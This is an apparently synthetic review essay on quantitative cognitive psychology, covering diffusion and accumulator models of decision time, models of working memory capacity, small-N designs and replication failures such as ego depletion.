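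Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, tested a wider range of speeds than most earlier experiments. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgments about tilted stripes, at five levels of contrast and five levels of time pressure. Among the 15 people who responded fast enough under the strongest pressure, errors were 13 milliseconds faster than correct answers at that level and 38 milliseconds faster at the next, but 51 milliseconds slower with no pressure. The skew of the response times also fell and then rose across the pressure levels. A diffusion model in which contrast changed only the drift rate and pressure changed only the boundaries could not reproduce these U-shaped curves, and the fit was still imperfect when every parameter was free to change.

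Defenders of the model replied that the strongest time pressure had made people guess. They added a second process that produces answers in under 300 milliseconds at chance accuracy, and the combined model fitted the whole pattern, with contrast and time pressure affecting different parameters. Rafiei and Rahnev had argued that people weren't just reacting to the stimulus, because their accuracy was slightly above chance. But a mixture of guesses and real decisions would produce the same result, so the reply seems plausible. On this account, the model needs a second process at extreme speeds.

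Even a parameter that changes as predicted may not mean what its name suggests. Some researchers proposed that a manipulation must change perception if it biases the drift rate toward one answer, and judgment if it shifts the starting point. In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev tested this with 85 people, who saw a number such as 138 and decided whether it came from a distribution with an average of 120 or one with an average of 140. Nobody misperceives a printed 138, yet telling people that one distribution was more likely, or paid better, still biased the drift rate. A biased drift rate alone therefore doesn't show that perception has changed.

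### Slower thinking or more caution in age?

Older people respond more slowly in most laboratory tasks, and many psychologists concluded that thinking slows down from about age 20. Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed across the life-span*, tested this conclusion using data from almost 1.2 million people who had taken an online test of implicit racial bias, in which they sorted words and pictures into categories by pressing keys. The researchers ignored the bias and used the key presses as data on quick decisions.

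Average response times got longer from about age 20. In the model, people became more cautious from about 20, and their non-decision time grew from about 15. Their drift rate rose until about 30, stayed high through middle age and fell noticeably only after 60. For most of adult life, then, the slowing seems to come from caution and slower movements rather than slower processing of information. People of the same age also differed greatly from one another.

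The study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they aged. Outside researchers told Medical Xpress (2022) that the study should be repeated with a variety of tasks, and that the decline after 60 may partly reflect early Alzheimer's disease. Von Krause and colleagues point out that smaller studies with a wider range of tasks agree with their results.

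The failures of selective influence matter here too. Confusing caution with non-decision time would do little harm, because neither is mental speed. It would be more serious if caution raised the drift rate. If older people try harder because they care more about mistakes, their extra effort could hide some real slowing. The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but it can't separate mental speed from effort if the drift rate reflects both.

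### Can the model fit anything?

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) raised a more basic objection in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*. Their argument is easiest to see in the linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which each answer has its own accumulator. Each accumulator rises in a straight line without noise, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice.

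Suppose the threshold is 1 and both accumulators start at 0. If someone answers "left" after 0.5 seconds of deciding, the left accumulator must have had a speed of 2 and the right one a lower speed. An answer after 0.8 seconds requires a speed of 1.25. We can translate any mixture of answers and times into speeds this way, so if the speeds may follow any distribution, some distribution will reproduce the data exactly. The diffusion model is equally flexible if its drift rates can follow any distribution and its noise can be as small as necessary.

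The models are therefore testable because they assume particular distributions, usually a normal one for drift rates and a uniform one for starting points. Researchers had mostly treated these choices as technical details. Jones and Dzhafarov also showed that assuming selective influence restricts the models only if one also assumes that speed instructions do not change the rate of accumulation. Several of the experiments described above contradict that second assumption.

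In *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models*, Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown answered that an infinitely flexible model can obviously fit anything, which is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century of work on decisions. The models that researchers actually use fix the distributions in advance and can fail, as with Rafiei and Rahnev's U-shaped curves. Heathcote and colleagues also mention an earlier test in which the diffusion model, with only one parameter free to vary, fitted real response times but not certain fake ones. Roberts and Pashler asked which outcomes a theory could not have fitted, and those fake response times are an example.

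The reply seems right about the published models, but it doesn't fully explain which assumption is responsible for a good fit. A good fit supports the combination of accumulating evidence and normally distributed drift rates. The case for accumulation would be stronger with an independent reason to expect the normal distribution.

A related problem is that rival models can mimic the diffusion model. Unlike the diffusion model, the linear ballistic accumulator has no noise within each trial and does not count evidence for one answer as evidence against the other, yet the two often make very similar predictions. In one reanalysis of a study of aging and memory, they led to the same conclusions. A researcher who wants to know whether older people are more cautious may therefore not need to choose between them. The choice matters more for a researcher studying the effects of hurrying, because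 in Dutilh and colleagues' data one model tended to attribute part of the effect to non-decision time and the other to ease.

Learning experiments can sometimes distinguish between rival models. Researchers have combined the diffusion model with learning from prediction errors, so that what people have learned about two options sets the drift rate. The most common version consistently fails to reproduce important features of response times as people learn. A version with racing accumulators, each driven by the advantage of one option over the other, avoids this problem.

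### Fitting billions of models

Until recently, comparing many versions of these models was slow, because each one needed its own fitting procedure. Newer methods simulate data from known parameters and train a neural network to estimate the parameters from the data. Training takes time, but the trained network fits new data almost instantly. Von Krause and colleagues used such networks because standard methods would have taken well over a year.

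A network of this kind normally works only for the experimental design it was trained on. *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by splitting an experiment into pairs of conditions, fitting each pair with the same network and combining the results. In simulations, this was about as accurate as the standard method and several orders of magnitude faster.

Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, trained one network for 14.6 billion model configurations. These include diffusion models, racing accumulators and a circular model for answers such as the angle of a line, and differ in which parameters are free and what affects those parameters. Training took about a day on a single graphics processor and used 192 million simulated data sets. It therefore covered at most 1.3% of the configurations, yet the network was only slightly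 less accurate than networks built for a single model. To test whether hurrying changes caution, drift rate or both, a researcher can now fit all three versions without training another network.

Estimating a model's parameters faster does not show that its assumptions are adequate, a problem Huang and colleagues call the "theory gap". When they applied the diffusion model to judgments about whether statements were true, its predicted response times were off by 110 milliseconds on average. In a model of how attention affects choice, neither their network nor one trained specially for the task could reliably estimate the parameter for how much people discount the option they are not looking at.

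The new methods also make it practical to extend the models to other kinds of answers. *Extending evidence accumulation models to bounded continuous self-report data* (Wu, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) presents two models of how people rate their feelings on a continuous scale. Both fitted the ratings and response times of 215 people well. One fitted better when a person's ratings were moderately spread out, and the other when they were very concentrated or very scattered. This helps researchers choose a model, but it doesn't show whether people with different rating habits decide in different ways.

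Outside the laboratory, accumulation models are still rarely tested on their ability to predict new data, which is harder than fitting old data. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that use these models to explain when drivers brake or pedestrians cross a road. Several found that accumulating evidence explains the timing better than a fixed delay does, but the models did not consistently outperform other kinds of models. Most of the publications tested their model only on the data used to fit it, so they don't show whether a driver's estimated caution at one junction predicts what the same driver does at the next.

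## Models of working memory: capacity, precision and interference

Working memory briefly keeps a small amount of information available while a person thinks or acts, such as the subtotals in mental arithmetic. In *Benchmarks for Models of Short Term and Working Memory*, Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018) counted about 11,600 articles with "working memory" in the title and noted that the field has no agreed definition beyond this core meaning. Researchers in this area use *capacity* to mean the amount that working memory can hold, not an ability that needs explaining.

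In 1956 George Miller put the capacity of working memory at about seven *chunks*, groups that a person remembers as single units. Nelson Cowan later revised the number to about four, as *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts. The two numbers differ partly because they reflect different standards of accuracy. Young adults correctly recall a list of about seven digits half the time, but they reliably recall only three to five.

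### From a verbal model to computed ones

Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known theory of working memory in 1974. A "phonological loop" holds words and other sounds, a "visuospatial sketchpad" holds images and places, and a "central executive" directs both. The theory accounts for many results in a general way. For instance, people recall the letters B D G P T V, which sound alike, less well than F K L R X Y, as we would expect if they store letters by sound.

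The theory doesn't explain how the loop keeps items in order. In *serial recall*, the standard task, people hear or see a short list and repeat it in the same order. Most of their mistakes involve order, and only about 20% are item errors, such as leaving out a letter. Hurlstone's *Serial Recall* describes how this gap in the theory led researchers to write computer models, some based on the phonological loop and others competing with it.

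The oldest explanation of how people recall items in order is *chaining*, in which each item is the cue for the next. In a list like B K P R, where B and P sound alike, people recall K and R at least as well as they recall items in the same positions in a list of distinct sounds. Chaining predicts they should do worse, because easily confused letters should be poor cues. Chaining also predicts that someone who starts the list A B C with B will go on to C, but people go back to A about twice as often.

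*The primacy model* (Page and Norris, 1998) proposed a simple alternative that needs no links between items. Each item in the list gets less activation than the one before. To recall the list, the model adds random noise to the activations, picks the strongest item, suppresses it so that it can't be picked again, and repeats. The activations also decay with time.

Suppose that A has an activation of 3, B of 2 and C of 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The model then recalls A first 73% of the time, B 22% and C 5%. Most of its errors are therefore recalling an item close to the correct one in the list, as people's are. If the remaining activations decay by half after each recall, the model gets the first position right 73% of the time, the second 48% and the third 64%. People recalling lists of six consonants show a similar pattern, with accuracy falling steeply after the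 first position and rising slightly at the end. In the model, accuracy rises at the end because suppression has removed the competitors. Without decay, accuracy at the third position would be 76%, higher than at the first.

The model also explains why people go back to A. If B wins the first round by mistake, A is still stronger than C, and in this example it wins the next round about three times out of four. This follows from the gradient and the suppression, without an extra parameter.

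The primacy model has a second stage in which the chosen letter competes with letters that sound like it. This accounts for why people recall B D G P T V less well than F K L R X Y. The model also predicts that a distinct letter's neighbors make no difference to how well people recall it. But a later finding contradicts this prediction. When researchers control for guessing, people recall a distinct letter slightly better among letters that sound alike than among other distinct letters.

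### Testing the mechanisms of serial recall

People sometimes mistakenly recall an item from the previous list, often in the position it had there. The primacy model can't explain these errors because it stores only the items' relative strengths, not their positions. Many models therefore add *position marking*, which links each item to an internal signal that changes gradually through the list.

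Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky used response times to tell such mechanisms apart. People are slow when they recall an item too early, and slower the further it has moved. When they recall an item too late, their speed hardly depends on the distance. Position marking alone predicts a V-shaped curve, with early and late errors equally slow. A gradient with suppression predicts that responses keep getting faster from the earliest errors to the latest. Combining all three mechanisms gives the observed shape, a slope that flattens for late errors. Response times are a much stricter test than accuracy, which most of the models can fit.

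Farrell and Lewandowsky also tested suppression, using trials on which people had made exactly two errors before the last position. As suppression predicts, people did better on the last item when both errors were list items in the wrong place, because all the earlier items had then been recalled and suppressed. When both errors were items from outside the list, two earlier items were still available to compete with the last one.

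Researchers have also tested what drives the signal that marks each item's position. When people can't predict the pauses in a list, an item with long pauses around it is no easier to recall, which is evidence against a signal that simply changes with time. Rhythm does affect recall, however. Tom Hartley and colleagues tested nine-digit lists with 27 patterns of grouping and found that recall improves with the product of the group sizes, which is 27 for three groups of three and 12 for groups of two, six and one. Their model, in which the rhythm of the speech drives the signal, reproduces both this rule and the lack of benefit for isolated items.

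These models differ more in how they explain forgetting. The primacy model assumes decay, while others assume that items interfere with one another. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* used the primacy model to simulate how people recall lists containing familiar groups of words, but noted that replacing decay with interference would make no difference in those simulations.

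### Slots, a shared resource or interference

Researchers who study visual memory have mostly asked how much people can hold, and in how much detail. In a common task, a person briefly sees several colored squares. After a short delay, the experimenter marks where one square was, and the person picks its color on a color wheel.

Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck (2008) treated the answers as a mixture of memories and guesses:

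p(error) = m × bell(error) + (1 − m) × 1/360

Here m is the probability that the marked square is in memory, and "bell" is a bell-shaped curve around the true color. Guesses fall evenly over the 360 degrees of the wheel. In Zhang and Luck's theory, memory has about three *slots*, so with six squares m is about one half. With one square, all three slots can hold copies of it, and averaging three independent copies reduces the spread of the errors to 1/√3, or 58%, of the spread with one copy. The theory therefore predicts that precision gets worse up to three squares, then stays the same while guesses increase.

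Paul Bays and Masud Husain (2008) argued instead that people divide a limited *resource* among all the items, so precision keeps falling with each added item. Klaus Oberauer and Hsuan-Yu Lin (2017) explained the limit by *interference*. In their model, a location marked by the experimenter serves as a retrieval cue, and everything in memory competes to be retrieved. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of a talk, *An Interference Model of Visual Working Memory*, the other two theories instead assume that retrieval depends on how much of a resource each item received.

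| Theory | What limits memory | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | A few slots, each holding one item | Beyond about three items, guesses increase but precision stays the same |
| Shared resource | A fixed amount to divide among items | Precision keeps falling, and important items can get a larger share |
| Interference | Competition between items at retrieval | Wrong items intrude more often if they were close to the marked place |

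Zhang and Luck found that precision leveled off, but Ronald van den Berg and Wei Ji Ma showed in 2014 that this is poor evidence for slots. They simulated data from a model with slots and from one without. They needed more than a million trials to tell the two apart reliably from the leveling-off, but fewer than 1,000 when they compared the models on the raw data.

Flexible sharing is harder to explain with slots, because three or four indivisible slots leave little room to adjust how much each item gets. *No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task* cites several experiments in which people remembered an item more precisely when it was more likely to be tested. In the paper's own task, offering people more money did not improve their memory overall. People seem to find it easier to choose which items get the resource than to increase the total.

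People also sometimes report the color of the wrong square. *Oculomotor rehearsal in visuospatial working memory* found more such errors with more items, although a slot that stores a color together with its place should prevent them. The experiments mostly favored a shared resource, but a task that occupied people's attention increased guessing about places without making the remaining answers less precise, which did not fit that account well. Oberauer and Lin's theory predicts wrong-item errors from competition between items, and their experiments confirmed that people most often confuse an item with those near it.

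Comparing complete models can be misleading, because each bundles several assumptions. Van den Berg, Edward Awh and Ma (2014) therefore ran a *factorial comparison*, crossing assumptions about precision, the number of items remembered and wrong-item errors to make 32 models. They fitted all of them to ten experiments with 164 people. In the best models, precision was continuous and varied across items and trials. The number of items remembered probably varied too, and averaged about six in the best model, well above three or four. The evidence was strongly against all six previously published models. This counts against both fixed slots and the simplest version of an equally shared resource, but the comparison predates Oberauer and Lin's model.

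### Counting items or measuring strength

A simpler visual task is *change detection*. A person sees six colored squares, then one square in one of the old places, and says whether its color has changed. The usual measure of capacity in this task is Cowan's K:

K = N(H − FA)

N is the number of squares, and H and FA are the hit and false-alarm rates for reporting a change. The formula assumes that K of the N squares are in memory and that the person knows the answer for those. For the others, the person guesses "change" with probability g. Then

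H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

FA = (1 − K/N)g

and subtracting one from the other leaves K/N.

A person with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 has a K of 6 × 0.60 = 3.6. Another person, with a hit rate of 0.94 and a false-alarm rate of 0.45, has a K of 6 × 0.49, or about 2.9. The first person seems to hold more squares, but d′ is about 1.7 for both, so according to signal detection theory they differ only in their criterion. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate caused the same confusion in research on belief bias.

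K, the estimated number of items a person remembers, is correct if memory is all or nothing. Williams, Robinson and colleagues tested this assumption in *You cannot "count" how many items people remember in visual working memory* (2022). People's confidence ratings fitted a signal detection model with equal variances and no separate guessing state. When the experimenters shifted people's response criterion, K changed by roughly 30% although memory did not.

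In *Psychophysical scaling reveals a unified theory of visual memory strength*, Schurgin, Wixted and Brady (2020) had already applied the same reasoning to the color wheel. In *Behind the Paper*, they recall realizing that choosing a color on the wheel is a forced choice among 360 alternatives. A color that someone has just seen feels familiar, and so do similar colors. Familiarity falls roughly exponentially with distance from the color seen, much as in Shepard's law, and researchers can measure this curve separately by asking people how similar colors look. The model multiplies the curve by d′, adds noise to each color's familiarity and picks the most familiar color.

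Suppose that d′ is 1.7, that a nearby shade has a similarity of 0.5 to the studied color, and that distant colors have a similarity of 0. The average familiarity is then 1.7 for the studied color, 0.85 for the nearby shade and 0 for the distant colors. There are many distant colors on the wheel, so noise sometimes makes one of them the most familiar, and all of them are equally likely to be chosen this way. This produces the flat tail of errors that Zhang and Luck attributed to guessing. The new model explains these errors without guessing, and it doesn't treat precision and the number of items in memory as separate quantities. Brady, Schurgin and Wixted say in *No distinction between 'capacity' and 'precision'* that mixture models have led to hundreds of influential claims about working memory, long-term memory and consciousness.

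The same d′ also predicts other tasks. If the person has to choose between the studied color and one other, the probability of a correct answer is

P = Φ( d′(1 − similarity) / √2 )

which gives 89% against a distant color and 73% against the nearby shade, with nothing left to adjust. Few theories in this area make such exposed predictions.

Ivan Tomić and Paul Bays tested the model's central assumption in *Perceptual similarity judgments do not predict the distribution of errors in working memory*. They measured similarity judgments and memory errors in the same people for four kinds of visual feature. The similarity curves differed strongly from the curves that best fitted the memory errors, and a person's similarity curve did not predict their errors. An exponential-like curve had no general advantage over the traditional bell-shaped one. Oberauer's factorial comparison of measurement models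 (2023) allows precision to vary separately from memory strength.

These replies weaken the claim that perception alone determines the shape of the errors, and with it the case for describing memory by a single number. They do not remove the problem with K, which arises whenever memories vary in strength. The single-number model also does not explain why d′ falls as people try to remember more items, so it does not settle the dispute between resource and interference accounts.

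### The benchmark list

With so many models and findings, researchers can easily choose the findings that suit their own model. Oberauer, Lewandowsky and 14 colleagues, who disagreed about most of the theories, tried to fix this by agreeing on which findings every model should explain. They collected candidate findings at a meeting in 2013, surveyed other experts on 110 candidates, and settled the list at a second meeting in 2015. The survey had 156 respondents, of whom 81 came from the more than 200 researchers invited directly and the rest from open invitations.

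To qualify, a finding had to replicate, hold across different tasks and materials, and help to decide between theories. The team then rated its priority. An A finding is general, and no theory of working memory may contradict it. A B finding applies to a narrower set of tasks, and a C finding is specialized or still uncertain. The drop in performance with more items got an A, and the limit of three to five items got a B. The tendency to recall the first item right after starting with the second got a C. The team's ratings could differ from those of individual experts. Half of the 26 experts who rated the advantage of sentences over random words gave it an A, but the team gave it a C because it applies only to verbal lists.

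Oberauer and colleagues share Roberts and Pashler's worry that a flexible model could also have fitted the opposite result, so they recommend giving more credit to a model that explains several benchmarks with the same parameter values. They wrote in 2018 that, by this standard, no existing model explained even the A-rated findings together.

Logie (2018), in *Scientific advance and theory integration in working memory*, objected that the ratings give too much weight to findings that many people have studied and too little to newer ones that may matter more. Logie also criticized the near absence of case studies of brain-damaged patients. André Vandierendonck thought the list was too narrow because it leaves out how people use working memory in reasoning, arithmetic and language, and has relatively few findings on visual and spatial memory.

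In *Benchmarks Provide Common Ground for Model Development*, Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues replied that explaining how memory contributes to understanding a sentence also requires a theory of sentences, so if the explanation fails, either the theory of memory or the theory of sentences could be wrong. They left out most case studies because one patient can't show how general a result is. They compared a model that explains only C-rated findings to an astronomical model that predicts a lunar eclipse but not the seasons.

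The comparison is a good argument for starting with the general facts, but Logie has a point about choosing between theories. Every serious model predicts that people do worse with more items, so the C-rated finding that people go back to item A after skipping it did more to rule out chaining. The team accepts that B and C findings may eventually distinguish better between theories, so the list is more useful as a minimum requirement for models than as a way of choosing between them.

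### How cumulative is this area?

Working memory models predict quantities, including whole distributions of errors and the shape of response-time curves, but their parameters carry over less well. Schurgin and colleagues' d′ is the clearest attempt at a parameter that does carry over, and its success depends on the disputed similarity curve. In serial recall, mainly the mechanisms transfer. Most of the standard findings with letters and words also appear with sequences of faces and places. A model of simple lists has also been extended to tasks in which people solve problems between items, by treating the problems as extra material that competes in memory.

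Later models of serial recall have kept much of what earlier ones explained. They retained the primacy model's gradient and suppression despite its failures, each of which researchers could trace to a particular assumption. The model keeps no record of position, so it cannot produce errors in which people recall an item from the same position in the previous list. It also assumes that similarity affects only retrieval, not how strongly people store each item, so it fails to predict the advantage of distinct letters among similar ones. Research on visual memory has less of this continuity. Ngiam criticizes its debates for setting two positions against each other, such as slots against variable precision, without specifying the models clearly. A factorial comparison is a good remedy because it shows which assumption is responsible for a poor fit.

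The largest gap is between models of lists and models of colored squares, which developed mostly apart. The benchmark team describes theories that "live side by side in their respective explanatory niches". Some researchers are now building connections. Lin and Oberauer (2022), in *An interference model for visual working memory*, extended their model from the color wheel to change detection, and *An interference model of visual working memory: serial-position effects* begins to extend it to lists. Tomić and Bays (2024), in *A dynamic neural resource model bridges sensory and working memory*, used a shared resource to connect working memory with the much more detailed visual memory that lasts for a fraction of a second after an image disappears.

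Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, see more agreement than this between the theories, and argue that the 1974 model has lasted because it is simple, robust and easy to apply. The model has been a useful framework and led to some of the computational models of serial recall. But because it leaves its mechanisms open, it is compatible with rival accounts of them, so its survival is weak evidence that the field is converging on one theory.

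## Measurement precision and many observations per person

All five areas have failures and unsettled disputes, but their researchers built on one another's results for decades, which Meehl rarely saw in social and personality psychology. One explanation is that they measured well and tightly controlled their experiments. Smith and Little (2018) defend this view in *Small is beautiful*. They argue that testing more people, the common advice for fixing unreliable findings, does not fix weak measurement, weak theories, or poor control of *error variance*, the variation in the data that the experimenter's manipulation does not explain.

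### What weak measurement rules out

A measure is *ordinal* if it shows only which of two things is greater. Suppose someone rates how tiring three tasks are on a scale from 1 to 7 and answers 2, 4 and 6. The ratings are equally spaced, but if tiredness grows with the square of the rating, the three amounts are 4, 16 and 36, and the second step is much larger than the first. Nobody knows how ratings relate to tiredness, so these answers can't test a theory that predicts equal steps or a logarithmic curve. They can test only predictions about which task is more tiring, because only the order stays the same however we stretch the scale. Meehl showed how often a worthless theory gets that kind of prediction right.

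Smith and Little also complain that predictions are sparse. A very complicated theory may be tested only by comparing two averages. The diffusion model, by contrast, has to fit the choices and the whole distribution of response times in many conditions at once.

Psychologists in many areas test a large group of untrained people for one session each and treat every difference between them as error variance. Vision scientists try to shrink the differences instead. They use practiced observers, because people vary most when a task is new to them, and they adjust the stimulus to each observer. If one person can just detect a pattern at 1% contrast and another at 2%, the experimenter might show the first person 3% and the second 6%, three times each person's threshold. If performance depends on contrast relative to threshold, the two should then perform alike.

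The behavioral psychologist Murray Sidman was even stricter and thought that "chance" was often just a name for variables the experimenter had failed to control, so a failed replication was a reason to look for those variables (Lakens, 2025, *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*). This is a good rule when the original finding is solid, but otherwise researchers may search for the hidden conditions of an effect that never existed.

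### One participant, one replication

In a *small-N design*, a few people each complete hundreds or thousands of trials, and researchers fit their model to each person separately. Articles in vision science often report only two or three observers, some of whom work in the laboratory. Smith and Little count each observer as a replication of the experiment. If there is no real effect and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance that three observers all show a positive result is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A flaw in the equipment or procedure could still produce the same false result for all three, so another laboratory should repeat the experiment.

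Hermann Ebbinghaus used an extreme version of this design in the 1880s. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, relearned them after various delays, and plotted how quickly he forgot. Like Fechner, he was his own subject. Both men knew the purpose of their experiments, yet their laws are still in the textbooks.

Such designs used to be normal. According to Smith and Little, the historian of psychology E. G. Boring went through the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* for 1916, 1933 and 1951 and found no large-sample studies in 1916, but by 1951 they made up more than half. The change followed the statistician R. A. Fisher's 1925 handbook, which gave researchers standard methods for comparing groups. Vision science kept using small samples, so its problems should now be among the worst if small samples were the main cause of unreliable findings. Smith and Little see no sign of this, but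 they are relying on their reading of the field, not a count of replications.

Averaging over individuals can also produce a curve that describes none of them. Suppose that ten animals each learn a task in a single step, one on trial 1, one on trial 2, and so on. Each animal's accuracy jumps, but the group's average rises steadily, as if each animal had learned gradually. How much averaging distorts the results depends on the task. For response times, fits of the diffusion model to suitably averaged data usually agree with the average of the individual fits. When each person has contributed only a few trials, pooled data often give better estimates than individual fits.

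### A simulation of response-time stages

Smith and Little simulated an experiment to show what group averages can hide. They chose Saul Sternberg's *additive factors method*, which uses response times to test whether two mental processes happen one after the other. Suppose that people name a digit in 500 milliseconds. Blurring the digit adds 50, and a more awkward way of answering adds 80. If blur slows only an early stage and the awkward answer slows only a later one, the two together should add 130. The test is the *interaction*:

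interaction = T(both) − T(blur only) − T(awkward answer only) + T(neither)

With times of 630, 550, 580 and 500, this comes to zero. The prediction is an exact value, like the predictions Meehl admired in physics.

Each simulated person contributed 400 response times in each of the four conditions. Some people had a true interaction, and the rest, from 10% to 90% depending on the sample, had almost none. Smith and Little analyzed the same data person by person and as a group, using only each person's average times for the group analysis.

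With four people, the individual tests detected even the smallest true interactions more than 90% of the time. The group analysis did about as well only when all four people had the interaction. If one person lacked it, the group test's power fell from nearly 100% to about 30%, and if two or more lacked it, the test almost never detected an interaction. Adding people helped, but the group analysis still had much less power than the individual tests until the sample reached 128. Even then, it did not show that the sample contained two kinds of people.

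The group analysis did badly partly because it answers a different question. Let B be the spread between people's true values, W the spread from trial to trial, N the number of people and n the number of trials each. The error in the group average is then

√(B²/N + W²/(N × n))

while the error in one person's own average is just W/√n. If B is 50 milliseconds, W is 200, and four people each do 400 trials, we know each person's average to within about 10 milliseconds but the population's only to within about 25. Endless further trials would barely improve the second figure. More people would improve it, which is why researchers who care about the population average are right to want large samples.

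The simulation also favors individual analysis, because Smith and Little chose a mixed population and gave everyone 1,600 trials. So it shows that averaging can hide differences between people, but not how often real people differ in this way. Smith and Little acknowledge that many researchers would now use a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the individuals and the population together.

In the 1970s, researchers proposed several models to explain why observers in detection experiments seemed to say yes about as often as signals occurred. In 1980, Dusoir tested 12 people individually and found that some did this and others did not, and that none of the models fitted everyone. Work on these models paused, then resumed with better models of how each trial affects the next. A large-sample study that reported only the average might not have revealed that each model failed for some people.

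### Ego depletion

*Ego depletion* is the idea that using self-control temporarily leaves people with less of it. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term in 1998, and *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* describes the usual comparison of willpower to a muscle that tires. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the typical experiment. One group starts with a task that demands self-control, such as the Stroop task, while the other gets an easy version in which the words and colors match. Everyone then does a second task that demands self-control. The theory predicts that the first group will do worse on the second task, but it doesn't predict how much worse.

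For years the evidence for depletion looked strong. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies, with 198 separate tests, that estimated the effect at d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. By Thurstone's formula, an effect of that size means a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time. But Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, note that another team corrected for bias in the smaller studies and got an effect close to zero.

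*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported results from 2,141 people in 23 laboratories, with d = 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Critics replied that depletion researchers did not normally use the tasks in that study. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore had experts propose suitable tasks, and ran the experiment with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. They found d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. At that effect size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen control about 52% of the time. This analysis left out 30% of the participants under exclusion rules set in advance. With everyone included, d rose to 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

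Vohs and colleagues also wanted to compare "no effect" with the effect that the theory predicts. The theory doesn't specify a size, so they used 0.30, roughly midway between the 0.62 of the old meta-analysis and the 0.04 of the 2016 replication. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect. They made no prediction about whether people with good self-control should be depleted more or less than others, because earlier studies had found both.

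The measures had no common unit either. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out letters according to an easy or a difficult rule. Their self-control score combined how long they kept tracing figures, two of which were impossible to complete, and how many sheets they used. In the other 16, people wrote a story, half of them without the letters A and N, and then guessed at things like the number of seeds in a watermelon. The ban on letters raised ratings of effort and difficulty far more than the difficult crossing-out rule did (d = 3.09 against 0.46). If harder work depletes people more, the story-writing group should have shown the larger effect, but its estimate was 0.01, against 0.12 for the crossing-out group. This doesn't clearly count against the theory, because nobody knows how to convert minutes of tracing into a number of good guesses.

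Englert and Bertrams argue that the 2021 study is evidence neither for nor against ego depletion. That seems too generous to the theory. The effort ratings show that the first tasks were more demanding for the depleted groups, and depletion researchers had used both second tasks before. But Vohs and colleagues had no comparable check that the second tasks measured self-control, so a defender can still reject that auxiliary assumption instead of the theory, which is the problem Meehl described.

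Meanwhile, other researchers had built further claims on the effect. One influential study of 60 people concluded that only those who *believe* willpower is limited become depleted. *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (Carruth, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes the study's statistical evidence as shaky.

Large samples showed that any average effect in these tasks is very small. But they could not provide a scale of self-control or a curve relating effort to depletion, so researchers had little to build on whether or not they found an effect.

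### Replication rates in social and cognitive psychology

Ego depletion might be an unrepresentative example. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) gives a broader comparison, reporting replications of 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the 97 original positive results, 35 replicated, whereas about 89 should have if all the effects were real and as large as reported. The replication rate was 25% in social psychology (14 of 55) and 50% in cognitive psychology (21 of 42).

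The cognitive studies replicated more often than the social ones, despite having fewer participants. In the specialized journals, the typical original sample was about 37 people in cognitive psychology and 73 in social psychology. The Open Science Collaboration suggests that the social effects were weaker to begin with, and that cognitive psychologists more often test the same person repeatedly and in several conditions, which removes much of the variation between people. This only loosely fits Smith and Little's argument, because half of the cognitive results also failed to replicate, effects shrank by similar amounts in both fields, and most of these experiments had far more participants and fewer trials than a typical vision study.

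A newer project found a similar rate for psychology as a whole. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, successfully replicated 49% of 58 psychology papers published from 2009 to 2018. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications.

### Where few observers are not enough

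Fechner and Ebbinghaus are famous because their results lasted, so they are a biased sample of single-observer research. Smith and Little acknowledge this, comparing it to judging the music of the 1960s by the songs people still play. They claim only that having one observer did not prevent these discoveries. They also list animal learning among the areas that use small samples without an obvious crisis, but the 15 failures to find blocking make this example less convincing. Kamin's blocking experiment is a poor example of a small-N design, though, because its crucial comparison used only one test presentation per rat.

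Studying only a few observers also reveals little about how people differ. If one person in five lacks an effect, there is a 41% chance that all the observers in a group of four will show it, and a 7% chance even in a group of 12. Observers who are members of a vision laboratory are also not a random sample of people. Smith and Little agree that questions about populations need large samples. This applies to most personality research and to comparisons such as von Krause and colleagues' study of mental speed at different ages.

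Many social events can't be repeated a thousand times with the same person. Vohs and colleagues had to exclude 42 people who already knew that the tracing puzzles were unsolvable, and the deception would not have worked on anyone on a second day. Small-N designs need trials that have little effect on later ones, which is easier to arrange with a language model that starts each trial with no memory of earlier ones. When taking part changes the person, Smith and Little recommend using more participants. Some of the neglect of small-N designs is probably also habit. *Why Can't We Be More Idiographic in Our Research?* notes that graduate programs rarely teach the intensive study of individuals.

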